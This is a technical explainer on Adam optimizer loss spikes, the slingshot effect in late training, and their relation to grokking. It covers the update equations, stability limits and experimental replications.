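# Adam loss spikes and the slingshot effect: optimizer instability or change in the learned solution

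## Adam's update rule, cross-entropy training and grokking

Adam is a standard optimizer in deep learning, an algorithm that computes how far to move each of a neural network's weights at each training step. Networks trained with Adam sometimes show loss spikes, which are sudden large rises in the training loss that then subside. One kind occurs very late in training, when the network already classifies every training example correctly, and can recur many times in a single run. The cycle around such a spike is called a slingshot, and researchers disagree about what happens to the network during it.

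Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, give a typical case. They trained a small Transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed prime. By about step 300, the network got nearly all its training problems right but did no better than guessing on problems held back for testing. The training loss sat near zero, then shot up, and accuracy on the held-out problems began to climb only after step 100,000. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, ran the same kind of task and found that each loss spike came with a jump in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps.

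One reading of a curve like this is that training reached a different solution, with the network memorizing its answers before the spike and afterwards computing them by some rule that also covers new problems. This fits Thilak and colleagues' observation that the network's internal features changed rapidly around the spike and hardly at all before it. The other reading is that the optimizer became unstable and the spike is a malfunction. Liu and colleagues trace it to a rounding error, and Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) treat it as a software bug and repair it in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*.

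Both readings could be true, because an instability could move the weights to a point from which training reaches a better solution. Liu and colleagues argue that the trigger is purely numerical, but they also suggest that the spikes may help the network generalize. Evidence about what triggers a spike is therefore not enough to establish how the spike affects the network.

### Adam's update rule

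The gradient g of a weight is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Plain gradient descent subtracts η·g from the weight, where η is the learning rate. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, replaced g with a ratio of two running averages, which the optimizer keeps separately for each weight w. At step t:

mₜ = β1·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1)·gₜ

vₜ = β2·vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2)·gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β1ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β2ᵗ)

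wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η·m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The first-moment estimate m averages recent gradients, and the second-moment estimate v averages their squares. Both start at zero, so they are too small early on, and the third line (bias correction) scales them up. This correction fades as the step count t grows. Besides the weights, Adam carries only m, v and t from one step to the next, and these three make up the optimizer state.

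The decay rates β1 and β2 set how long an old gradient affects the updates. Kingma and Ba's defaults are η = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. If gradients suddenly went to zero, m would halve in about seven steps, while v would take about 700. Grokking experiments often use β2 = 0.98, which shortens v's halving time to 34 steps. The small constant ε prevents division by zero and limits the effective learning rate, η/(√v + ε), which sets how far a gradient of a given size moves the weight.

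Take one weight that starts at 0.5, with the default settings. Its gradient is 0.1 at the first step and then drops to 0.001.

| Step | g | m | v | m̂ | √v̂ | Change in w | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01000 | 1.000 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | −0.00100 | 0.49900 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.00910 | 9.991 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0479 | 0.0707 | −0.00068 | 0.49832 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.00829 | 9.982 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0306 | 0.0577 | −0.00053 | 0.49779 |

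At step 2 the gradient is a hundred times smaller than at step 1, but the weight still moves about two thirds as far. Gradient descent with the same learning rate would have moved it by 0.0001 and then by 0.000001. The average v also reacts much more slowly than m, falling by less than 0.2% between steps 1 and 3 while m falls by 17%. In this example the lag makes the following steps too short, because v still reflects the large first gradient. Loss spikes involve the opposite case, where v has become too small for the new gradients.

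Dividing all three gradients by 1,000 would barely change the steps, because the factor cancels between m̂ and √v̂. The cancellation fails only when gradients get close to ε. A first gradient of 10⁻⁸ would produce a step half as long as the one in the table.

Kingma and Ba point out that, because of this normalization, Adam rarely moves a weight by much more than η in one step. The exception they give is a weight whose gradient was zero at every earlier step. Its first nonzero gradient can move it by η(1 − β1)/√(1 − β2), about 3.2η with the defaults. Steps this small could still wreck a trained network because the limit applies to each weight separately. If 400,000 weights each move by 0.001, the weight vector moves by about 0.63.

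### AdamW and weight decay

Many of the relevant experiments use AdamW, which differs from Adam in how it handles weight decay, the practice of shrinking every weight slightly toward zero at each step. The older method adds a penalty proportional to w² to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that this goes wrong with Adam. The penalty's gradient passes through m and v like any other gradient, so Adam divides it by √v too, and weights with large typical gradients shrink less than the rest. AdamW keeps the penalty out of the averages and shrinks the weights directly:

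wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)·wₜ − η·m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here λ is the strength of the decay. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) states that this version, with λ multiplied by the learning rate, is the one in the software library PyTorch. With λ = 0 it is the same as Adam, so Thilak and colleagues were in effect using Adam in the many slingshot experiments they ran with "AdamW" and zero weight decay.

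AdamW is now the default in many frameworks, usually with λ around 0.01, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). Grokking experiments that use weight decay tend to set λ much higher, often to 1. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, which would halve it in about 700 steps if gradient updates did not offset the decay.

### Why weights keep growing after a perfect fit

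A classifier's last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so class k gets probability e^(z_k) / Σⱼ e^(z_j). The cross-entropy loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability.

If the logits for three classes are 2, 0 and 0 and the first class is correct, that class gets a probability of 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. The prediction is already correct because the first logit is the largest. Doubling the last layer's weights (ignoring bias terms) doubles the logits to 4, 0 and 0. The prediction stays the same, but the loss drops to 0.036. Doubling them again lowers it to 0.0007. Barron and colleagues express this through the logit margin, the amount by which the correct logit exceeds the log of the summed exponentials of the others.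 The loss equals log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is above zero for every finite margin. Once a network fits its data, scaling up the last layer's weights always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it.

The gradient shrinks as the logits grow. For each logit, it equals the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Let r be the total probability assigned to the wrong classes. The correct logit then has gradient −r, and the wrong logits have positive gradients that add up to r, so the gradients sum to zero across all classes. In the example, r falls from 0.21 to 0.035 to 0.0007, dropping each time the logits double.

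A toy model with one weight w and loss e^(−w) shows roughly how fast the weights should grow. The gradient has size e^(−w), so each increase in w makes the next one smaller. Under gradient descent, w therefore grows like the logarithm of the number of steps t, and each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to w. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some linear rule classifies perfectly, the weight norm (the overall length of the weight vector) grows as log t while the loss falls as 1/t. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the analysis to deep networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. In these networks the norm grows even more slowly, as (log t)^(1/L).

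Soudry and colleagues also checked a real network, a convolutional image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), its last-layer norm only about doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5, while the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Part of that drop came when the training error was already well below 1%, so some late improvement in test accuracy is normal and doesn't require a loss spike.

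The growth before a slingshot is much faster, and Liu and colleagues describe it as close to exponential, in contrast with the logarithmic prediction. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the theorems concern gradient descent and these runs use Adam. In the toy problem with loss e^(−w), a learning rate of 0.001 and w starting at zero, gradient descent brings w to about 4.6 after 100,000 steps. Adam with β2 = 0.98 scales the shrinking gradients back up, so it adds nearly 0.001 to w every step. It brings w to about 18 in some 20,000 steps, and slows only when the gradient has shrunk to the size of ε. Adam should therefore produce faster-than-logarithmic growth even in exact arithmetic, but exponential growth requires some further mechanism.

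### Grokking

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data perfectly. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term in work on small tables of operations such as x/y modulo 97. Each table entry is an equation, and the network trains on a random portion of the equations and has to fill in the rest. Every number appears as an arbitrary symbol, so the input doesn't show that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols stand for numbers. The network can learn structure only from how the symbols combine in the training equations.

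Their best-known run trained a two-layer Transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the division table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In another task, the network learned to multiply permutations of five objects. When it trained on around 25–30% of the data, reducing that share by one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%.

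Power and colleagues used AdamW with weight decay λ = 1 for most of their experiments, and found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most other interventions. For the division run, which produced their famous curve, they switched to plain Adam without weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. Nothing restrains the growth of the weights in this setting, and Thilak and colleagues based their slingshot experiments on it. The definition of grokking doesn't include loss spikes, and whether they are related to the delayed generalization is a separate question.

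### Curvature and the limit on the learning rate

The usual explanation for an unstable optimizer is that the learning rate is too large for the curvature of the loss. The simplest case is a single weight with loss ½·a·w², where a is the curvature. The gradient is a·w, so one step of gradient descent gives

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa)·wₜ

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is below the stability threshold, 2/η, that factor lies between −1 and 1 and the weight converges. If a is above the threshold, the factor is less than −1, and each step takes the weight across the minimum to a point farther away. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a curvature of 20. A learning rate of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, and after ten steps about a tenth of the original distance remains. A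 learning rate of 0.11 gives −1.2, and ten steps multiply the distance by about six.

With many weights, the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, takes the place of a. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. On a quadratic loss, each direction behaves like the one-weight case, so a single eigenvalue above 2/η is enough to cause divergence. A quadratic approximates a network's loss only near a given point. Cohen and colleagues found that under full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, the largest eigenvalue tends to rise to 2/η and then hover there, while the loss oscillates but falls over the longer term. They named this regime the edge of stability.

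Cohen and colleagues also observed that with cross-entropy the largest eigenvalue usually drops at the end of training. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit margin is r(1 − r), which goes to zero as the network becomes confident. Training should therefore become more stable once the network has fitted its data, at least under gradient descent, so late loss spikes seem at first to contradict the theory.

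Adam can produce loss spikes even on a simple quadratic loss. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran gradient descent and Adam on ½w², where gradient descent converges for any learning rate below 2. With Adam, the loss fell steadily for a while and then spiked, even at learning rates far below 2. The curvature of this function is 1 everywhere, so a change in the shape of the loss cannot have caused the spike.

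## The slingshot cycle and where it has been observed

Thilak and colleagues introduced the term "slingshot" for one full cycle in the norm of the last layer's weights, in which the norm grows rapidly, the training loss spikes, and the norm then plateaus. Slingshots are more specific than the spikes that Bai and colleagues produced on a quadratic loss, which can occur without a neural network and at any point in training.

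### One cycle, and the run that showed it

In the growth phase, the training loss is close to zero, the last layer's norm climbs fast, and the features feeding that layer hardly change. Then the network begins to misclassify training examples it had been getting right, the loss shoots up, and the norm stops growing. During the plateau, the loss fluctuates wildly and the features change again, until training settles and the norm starts to climb again. Test accuracy often rises sharply near the transition from growth to plateau, but a cycle counts as a slingshot even if it doesn't. Thilak and colleagues counted five clear cycles in a network they trained on only 1,000 images, where they expected no generalization.

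Their working example is the run on division modulo 97 in which test accuracy started to rise only after step 100,000. The network is a Transformer with two layers of width 128, four attention heads and about 450,000 parameters. They trained it with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, with β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.98, ε = 10⁻⁸ and no weight decay, on batches of 512 equations. At that batch size, a pass through half of the division table takes ten steps, so step 100,000 comes after about 10,000 passes. During the long wait, the loss on the held-out equations fell and then rose, before finally dropping quickly to zero.

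The definition contains no numbers. Thilak and colleagues write that they removed their attempts at a more rigorous one because they had no satisfactory theory of the effect. Nobody has set thresholds for how fast the norm must grow or how high the loss must go, so researchers mostly decide from the plots whether a run counts as a slingshot, which makes studies harder to compare. Liu and colleagues, for example, sort their runs by whether a loss spike occurred, without requiring a particular shape of the norm curve.

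The plateau is the least dependable part of the pattern. When Liu and colleagues trained a plain fully connected network, its last-layer norm grew continuously. The stepwise curve appeared when they added layer normalization, which rescales each example's features to a standard size, just before the last layer.

### Thilak and colleagues' catalogue

Most of the settings below are deliberately small, because a network fits a few hundred images quickly, which makes it practical to train into the late phase. None of the runs used weight decay. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A Vision Transformer is a Transformer that takes image patches as input, VGG11 is an older convolutional image classifier, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain stack of fully connected layers.

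| Network | Training data | Optimizer | Slingshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-layer Transformer | 18 modular arithmetic datasets | Adam | Yes, on all 18 |
| 2-layer Transformer | Modular division | SGD with momentum | No |
| 12-layer Vision Transformer | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW | Yes |
| 12-layer Vision Transformer | All 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW | Yes |
| VGG11-style network, with and without batch normalization | 200 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW | Yes |
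| 6-layer MLP | 200 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW | Yes |
| 6-layer linear network | 200 CIFAR-10 images | AdamW, RMSProp | Yes |
| 6-layer linear network | 200 CIFAR-10 images | Full-batch gradient descent with momentum | No |
| 4-layer fully connected network | 256 synthetic points | Adam | Yes |

The linear network result is the most informative in the table because a stack of linear layers can compute only a linear function. Slingshots can therefore occur without attention or any nonlinearity inside the network. Thilak and colleagues also observed them with RMSProp, an earlier optimizer that, like Adam, scales updates using a running average of squared gradients. They ran it without momentum, so slingshots don't require the first-moment estimate either.

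They found no slingshots with Adagrad, another adaptive optimizer. Adagrad divides by the square root of the *sum* of all past squared gradients, which can never shrink. In Adam and RMSProp, the denominator shrinks when gradients stay small for a long time. This difference suggests that a shrinking denominator may cause the slingshots, which fits their finding that slingshots also disappear with a large enough ε, the term that sets a minimum for the denominator.

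The synthetic points have 128 coordinates. Three carry information about the class, and the other 125 are random. Low-dimensional data produced no slingshots. Thilak and colleagues saw the effect only in classification, and all their main experiments used cross-entropy.

The absence of slingshots under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is weaker evidence than it looks. Thilak and colleagues trained on the division task with SGD for 1.5 million steps, three times as long as with Adam, at learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. But weights grow only logarithmically under gradient descent, so the predictions may never have reached the confidence level at which slingshots begin.

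*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) still described slingshots as an instability that appears only with adaptive optimizers, and left their cause open. An experiment by Liu and colleagues qualifies this. They trained with Adam until the loss was exactly zero, then switched to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000, about as large as Adam's effective learning rate can get with their settings. The loss spiked at nearly the same epoch as in the ordinary Adam run. Adam recovered and began the next cycle, but gradient descent diverged permanently. A huge step is apparently enough to cause one spike, and the adaptive denominator allows the cycle to repeat because it grows again after the spike and shortens the steps.

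### The journal version

The 2022 paper claimed that, without explicit regularization, grokking happens "almost exclusively" at the onset of slingshots and is absent without them. *The Slingshot Effect* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, says "predominantly" instead, but still claims that grokking does not occur without slingshots. The new title also drops the word "grokking" and presents the effect as a late-stage anomaly of adaptive gradient methods. Apple, where the researchers worked, lists the journal version under a title that narrows this to the "Adam-Family" of optimizers, which is consistent with the negative result with Adagrad.

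The abstract still describes the same cycle in the last layer's norm and says that no known theory of optimization explains it. According to Liu and colleagues, the journal version also notes a possible resemblance to the runaway growth of logits in large language models.

### Replications

Liu and colleagues ran the most systematic replication, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. They tested seven combinations of network and dataset, and the loss spiked in six: a Transformer and an MLP on modular division, and an MLP, a Vision Transformer, and VGG11 with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10. They repeated the four CIFAR-10 cases with five random seeds each, and the loss spiked in all 20 runs.

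The exception was ResNet18, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers. Its residual probability r, the probability left on wrong classes, kept falling quickly, while in the other networks it fell slowly or stalled before the spike. Liu and colleagues think ResNet18 passes through the dangerous stage too fast for the instability to build up. This fits their theory, but one architecture is only a weak test of it.

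They also checked whether slingshots are an artifact of tiny datasets. With full-batch Adam, they trained on 200, 2,000, 20,000 and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and saw distinct spikes at every size.

Other groups encountered the spikes while studying grokking. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) describes a loss that reaches zero and then periodically shoots up and decays. Clipping the gradient, which caps its length at each step, made these spikes smaller and slowed generalization but did not prevent it.

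*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports significant slingshots in two-layer Transformers but none in many one-layer models, which still grokked with weight decay or other regularization. It also reports that lowering the numerical precision of the loss calculation could induce slingshots in a one-layer model, an early sign that rounding errors are involved.

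Slingshots attracted interest because test accuracy jumped with them, but the newest replication includes spikes that lowered it. Barron and colleagues trained networks to compute a² + b² modulo 97 with no weight decay and an unusually small ε of 10⁻¹⁶, using five random seeds. Around step 1,250, a single spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. On a³ + b, test accuracy fell from 60% to 21%.

One result conflicts with Thilak and colleagues' catalogue, in which all the slingshots occurred at zero weight decay. The task was sparse parity, which is to determine whether the number of ones among a few relevant positions in a string of bits is odd or even. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 40-bit strings with three relevant positions, showed slingshots with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.01 and otherwise default settings, but not with plain Adam or when weight decay was zero.

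Weight decay plausibly explains the sparse-parity result. Once the gradients have almost vanished, it is the main thing still moving the weights, and it can shrink them until the network starts to misclassify training examples again. In runs that slingshot without weight decay, something else must bring the gradients back, and Liu and colleagues argue that it is a drift caused by rounding errors. Their analysis assumes a network deep enough to produce more or less arbitrary features, and they acknowledge that it may oversimplify shallow networks. Shallow networks might therefore lack this drift, which would also be consistent with the absence of slingshots in one-layer Transformers. Nobody has tested this by varying depth alone, and there may be several late instabilities that look alike on a loss curve.

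### Catapults and the edge of stability

Two other kinds of instability resemble slingshots. The first is the catapult, which occurs under ordinary or stochastic gradient descent when the initial learning rate is too large for the curvature at the starting point. The loss rises at first, then falls once the weights reach a region of lower curvature. A catapult happens once, early in training, whereas slingshots happen repeatedly, late in training, and with adaptive optimizers.

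Slingshots don't need a large learning rate either. Liu and colleagues tried rates from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵ and found that smaller ones were *more* prone to slingshots, the opposite of what one would expect from a catapult. They explain this by arguing that small steps settle into sharp minima, which fits poorly with their own argument that curvature vanishes late in training. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* reports that an extremely low learning rate made the spikes less visible. Both findings can hold if a low rate makes spikes more likely but smaller, since every Adam step scales with the learning rate η.

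The edge of stability is harder to separate from slingshots, and Thilak and colleagues at first leaned toward an explanation of this type. They proposed that the norm grows until the curvature becomes too large for the optimizer, which then flings the weights into another region (hence the name). In support, they found that curvature along the direction of each update peaked briefly whenever the norm stopped growing, on four arithmetic tasks. But the spike could equally have caused this peak. With cross-entropy, curvature is tiny only while the network is confident and correct, so it has to rise as soon as the network misclassifies training examples.

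Liu and colleagues offer two main arguments that slingshots are something different. One is a proof that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian goes to zero as a network's predictions approach certainty on the correct classes. They conclude that late training stays far below the stability threshold. This follows for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, whose stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian, which is the Hessian rescaled by Adam's step size for each weight. If √v has fallen to 10⁻⁸, Adam's default settings give an effective learning rate of 50,000, and a curvature of only 0.001 is enough to make the steps unstable.

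Their experiment with a network only 20 units wide is more convincing. The network had both early and late loss spikes when trained in float32, the usual number format, which has about seven significant digits. When they switched to float64, which has about sixteen, only the late spikes disappeared. The early spikes came while the largest Hessian eigenvalue was still large, as expected at the edge of stability. One run can therefore contain both kinds of spike, and the loss curve alone may not be enough to tell them apart.

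### Why ordinary training rarely shows slingshots

One reason is that the runs have to be very long. Liu and colleagues trained their image classifiers for 10,000 epochs, far longer than most people would. They also left out data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that keeps a network from seeing exactly the same picture repeatedly.

Thilak and colleagues also varied weight decay from 0.1 to 1 on division, addition and multiplication. They found that slingshots faded as the decay got stronger, while high validation accuracy arrived much sooner. In the main text they describe training in these runs as stable, but in the appendix they report visible instability in the loss at both 0.1 and 1.

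Liu and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay with a theorem that AdamW keeps each weight below roughly 1/λ, which limits the logits and so keeps the network from becoming confident enough for rounding errors to matter. This limit is tight at λ = 1, but the common value of 0.01 allows weights as large as 100, so the bound alone can't explain why ordinary AdamW training is free of slingshots. Even with λ = 1, Barron and colleagues got repeated spikes on addition modulo 31. Those runs ended at 94% test accuracy on average, compared with 100% when they corrected the rounding error.

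According to Liu and colleagues, mini-batches also help prevent slingshots, because the noise makes it unlikely that a network becomes extremely confident about all its training examples at once. The examples it predicts with less confidence keep producing gradients, which stop v from shrinking. In a VGG11 run with batches of 256 images, about half the examples had a loss of exactly zero after a million steps, but no slingshot occurred.

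This protection does not always prevent slingshots. Modular arithmetic has no mislabeled or ambiguous examples, so a network's predictions can approach certainty on all of them. Thilak and colleagues' division run went through slingshots with mini-batches of 512. Their Vision Transformer also went through slingshots on the full CIFAR-10 training set, whose images are noisy.

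## How a slow second-moment estimate lets the loss spike

Adam's effective learning rate is η/(√v + ε), so it rises as shrinking gradients lower v. If the curvature of the loss stays the same, the steps eventually become too large to be stable. This may do little harm, because unstable steps produce larger gradients, which raise v and shorten the steps again. Bai and colleagues argue that loss spikes occur when this correction comes too late.

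### Adam's stability limit

For a single weight with loss ½·a·w², gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηa at each step and diverges once a exceeds 2/η. The same argument works for Adam over a stretch of steps so short that v barely changes. Suppose first that β1 = 0, so that m is simply the latest gradient. One step then gives

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − η·a/(√v + ε))·wₜ

This is gradient descent with the curvature a/(√v + ε) in place of a, so the weight diverges when that rescaled curvature exceeds 2/η.

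A network has many weights, each with its own v. Dividing each row of the Hessian by the corresponding weight's √v + ε gives the preconditioned Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue, the preconditioned curvature, replaces a/(√v + ε) in the stability condition, so the steps are unstable if it exceeds 2/η. The preconditioned Hessian is not symmetric, but it has the same eigenvalues as a symmetric matrix, so they are real and the one-weight argument applies along each eigenvector.

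Momentum raises the limit. Let a now stand for the curvature after rescaling. With β1 above zero, the weight moves by −η·mₜ, where mₜ = β1·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β1)·a·wₜ. The previous move fixes the previous m, since η·mₜ₋₁ = wₜ₋₁ − wₜ. Substituting this gives

wₜ₊₁ = [1 + β1 − η(1 − β1)a]·wₜ − β1·wₜ₋₁

Some solutions of this equation multiply w by the same factor q at every step, and q must satisfy

q² − [1 + β1 − η(1 − β1)a]·q + β1 = 0

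For small positive a, both values of q are less than 1 in size, so w shrinks. As a increases, one of them reaches −1, where w flips sign at every step without shrinking. Setting q = −1 gives the limit:

a = (2/η)·(1 + β1)/(1 − β1)

At the usual β1 = 0.9, the second factor is 19 and the limit is 38/η. The factor is 19 because successive gradients mostly cancel. An unstable weight overshoots the minimum at every step, so its gradient alternates between +g and −g, and the running average settles at a size of g·(1 − β1)/(1 + β1), or g/19.

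### Training at the limit

Real training changes v at every step, so the limit might not apply. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, tested whether it does on a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. They took v from the middle of an ordinary Adam run, then retrained the network from scratch with v frozen at those values. The preconditioned curvature rose to 38/η and stayed there. With ordinary full-batch Adam it did the same for β2 from 0.9 to 0.999 and at every learning rate they tried, except that at extremely small learning rates it sometimes leveled off below the limit. When they changed β1, the plateau moved to the value given by the formula. They named this regime the adaptive edge of stability.

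Adam can go further into sharply curved regions than gradient descent at the edge of stability, because gradient descent has a fixed limit on the curvature. As the loss becomes more sharply curved, Adam's second-moment estimate v grows, and the preconditioned curvature stays at the limit while the largest eigenvalue of the original Hessian usually keeps rising. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this ability, together with the higher limit from momentum, may explain why Adam is so forgiving.

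Training at the stability limit therefore doesn't have to cause loss spikes. Cohen and colleagues found the same plateau with eight variants of adaptive optimizers. One was Adagrad, whose denominator never shrinks and with which Thilak and colleagues saw no slingshots. Whether an instability stays small must depend on something other than reaching the limit.

An earlier study had already found that the two decay rates matter. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, trained networks with squared loss and a fixed learning rate of 0.001, and distinguished three kinds of late training:

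| β1 | β2 | Late training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | Large, repeated spikes |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Small, rapid oscillations at a low loss |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | Blows up |

The first row contains Adam's default settings. The pattern also held for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images, where the defaults gave large late spikes, while β1 and β2 values close to each other made the loss fall smoothly and faster. ResNet18 was the only architecture that did not spike in Liu and colleagues' replication of slingshots, which used cross-entropy. This suggests that spikes under squared loss and slingshots may have different causes.

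Ma and colleagues traced the instability to the minimum, where the gradient is zero, so v decays to zero and the effective learning rate approaches η/ε. Without momentum, the minimum is stable only if η is below 2ε divided by the largest curvature. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and a curvature of 1, η must be below 2 × 10⁻⁸. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026) cites a proof that RMSProp is guaranteed to converge below this limit on strongly convex losses, and notes that above it the weights can stay bounded without converging.

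At any practical learning rate, Adam cannot settle at a minimum with fixed curvature, but it can oscillate around one harmlessly. Ma and colleagues showed that RMSProp on the loss ½w² ends up alternating between w = η/2 and w = −η/2. The gradient then always has size η/2, so √v is also η/2 and the effective learning rate is exactly 2, the stability limit for a curvature of 1. The loss spikes only if the effective learning rate rises well above the stability limit and stays there.

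### How v falls behind the gradient

Bai and colleagues' main example shows this on the same loss, ½w², with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the preconditioned curvature equals the effective learning rate, η/√v. According to the derivation, instability should begin when this ratio reaches 38. Bai and colleagues ran Adam at a range of learning rates and found that the ratio was close to 38 each time the loss began to spike.

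In the run that Bai and colleagues describe in detail, the effective learning rate crosses the limit at epoch 782. The gradient then starts to grow, but √v keeps shrinking by a factor of about 0.995 (√0.99) per step, as it would if the gradient were zero. They call this mismatch decoupling. The second-moment estimate v starts to rise only at epoch 845, bringing the effective learning rate back under the limit.

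The update rule for v explains the delay. Rearranged, it reads

vₜ − vₜ₋₁ = (1 − β2)·(gₜ² − vₜ₋₁)

so v rises only once the gradient is larger than √v. Before the crossing, the gradient had been shrinking much faster than √v could. In nearly the whole stable range, both values of q have size √β1, so with β1 = 0.9 the weight and its gradient shrink by about 5% per step. √v can never shrink by more than 0.5% per step. After hundreds of steps, the gradient is many orders of magnitude below √v, and it has to grow back through all of them before v responds.

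By the equation for q, w grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step when the preconditioned curvature is 5% above the limit. If √v shrinks by 0.5% per step from epoch 782 to epoch 845, the preconditioned curvature ends up 37% above the limit, and by then w triples at every step. Over the 63 steps, w grows by a factor of roughly 10¹⁹.

With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, Bai and colleagues got only small oscillations. The same arithmetic suggests that this is because √v keeps up with the gradient. In the stable range, the gradient now shrinks by about 23% per step, while √v can shrink by up to 29%. When the steps become unstable, √v is therefore already close to the gradient's magnitude, and v responds almost at once as the gradient grows.

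The table shows how quickly √v changes for three common values of β2. The third column is for a gradient that drops to zero, and the fourth is for one that jumps to a much higher level and stays there. The last column shows how large a single gradient must be, as a multiple of √v, to double √v in one step.

| β2 | Largest fall in √v per step | Steps for √v to halve | Steps for √v to reach half the new gradient | Gradient that doubles √v in one step |
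|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 27 | 6 | 8 × √v |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 138 | 29 | 17 × √v |
| 0.999 | 0.05% | 1,386 | 288 | 55 × √v |

A β2 close to 1 delays the crossing, because √v takes longer to fall, but it makes the eventual spike larger. The gradient has longer to shrink, and v responds more weakly when the gradient returns. Bai and colleagues saw this in a small regression network without momentum, where high β2 values gave pronounced spikes and low values gave denser but smaller oscillations.

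Rounding errors do not contribute to the loss spikes in the quadratic example. When Bai and colleagues repeated it with η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻³, which keeps the effective learning rate at or below 1, the loss fell to around 10⁻³⁰⁰ without a spike.

### Five stages, and what the proofs cover

Bai and colleagues divide a spike into five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily.
2. The gradients shrink, v decays, and the preconditioned curvature rises toward the limit.
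3. The preconditioned curvature passes the limit. The gradients grow while v continues to fall, and the loss shoots up.
4. The gradients overtake √v, and v starts to rise.
5. The preconditioned curvature drops below the limit, and the loss falls again.

This sequence provably occurs for one weight with loss ½w², provided that β1 = 0 and ε = 0. The initial v must equal the square of the initial weight, the weight must be larger than η/2, and β2 must not be too small. If w starts at 1 and η is 0.001, β2 must be above about 0.53, which is true of every setting in common use.

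The theorem guarantees one pass through the stages but not a second, and it does not give the height of the spike. These gaps matter because Adam with β1 = 0 is RMSProp apart from bias correction, and Ma and colleagues found that RMSProp settled into the steady hop between η/2 and −η/2 at every decay rate they tried on this function. The version of Adam in the proof also divides by the v from before the current gradient enters the average, which adds a one-step delay that standard Adam does not have.

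Momentum may cause the spikes to recur on a quadratic. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, ran Adam on ½x² for 250,000 steps with β1 between 0.8 and 0.999. In the second half of each run, they still found repeated crossings of the limit when β2 was close enough to 1. This is a simulation, and nobody has proved that the cycle continues.

In a second theorem, Bai and colleagues show that learning-rate decay can fail to prevent instability, even though the limit 38/η rises as η falls. When the learning rate falls as 1/(t + 1)^p, where t is the step count and p is between 0 and 1, the steps on ½w² cannot stay stable forever if β2 is close enough to 1. This is because v decays exponentially once the gradient is negligible, and an exponential eventually outpaces any power of t. The theorem does not cover schedules that bring the learning rate to zero, nor does it show that crossing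 the limit leads to a large spike.

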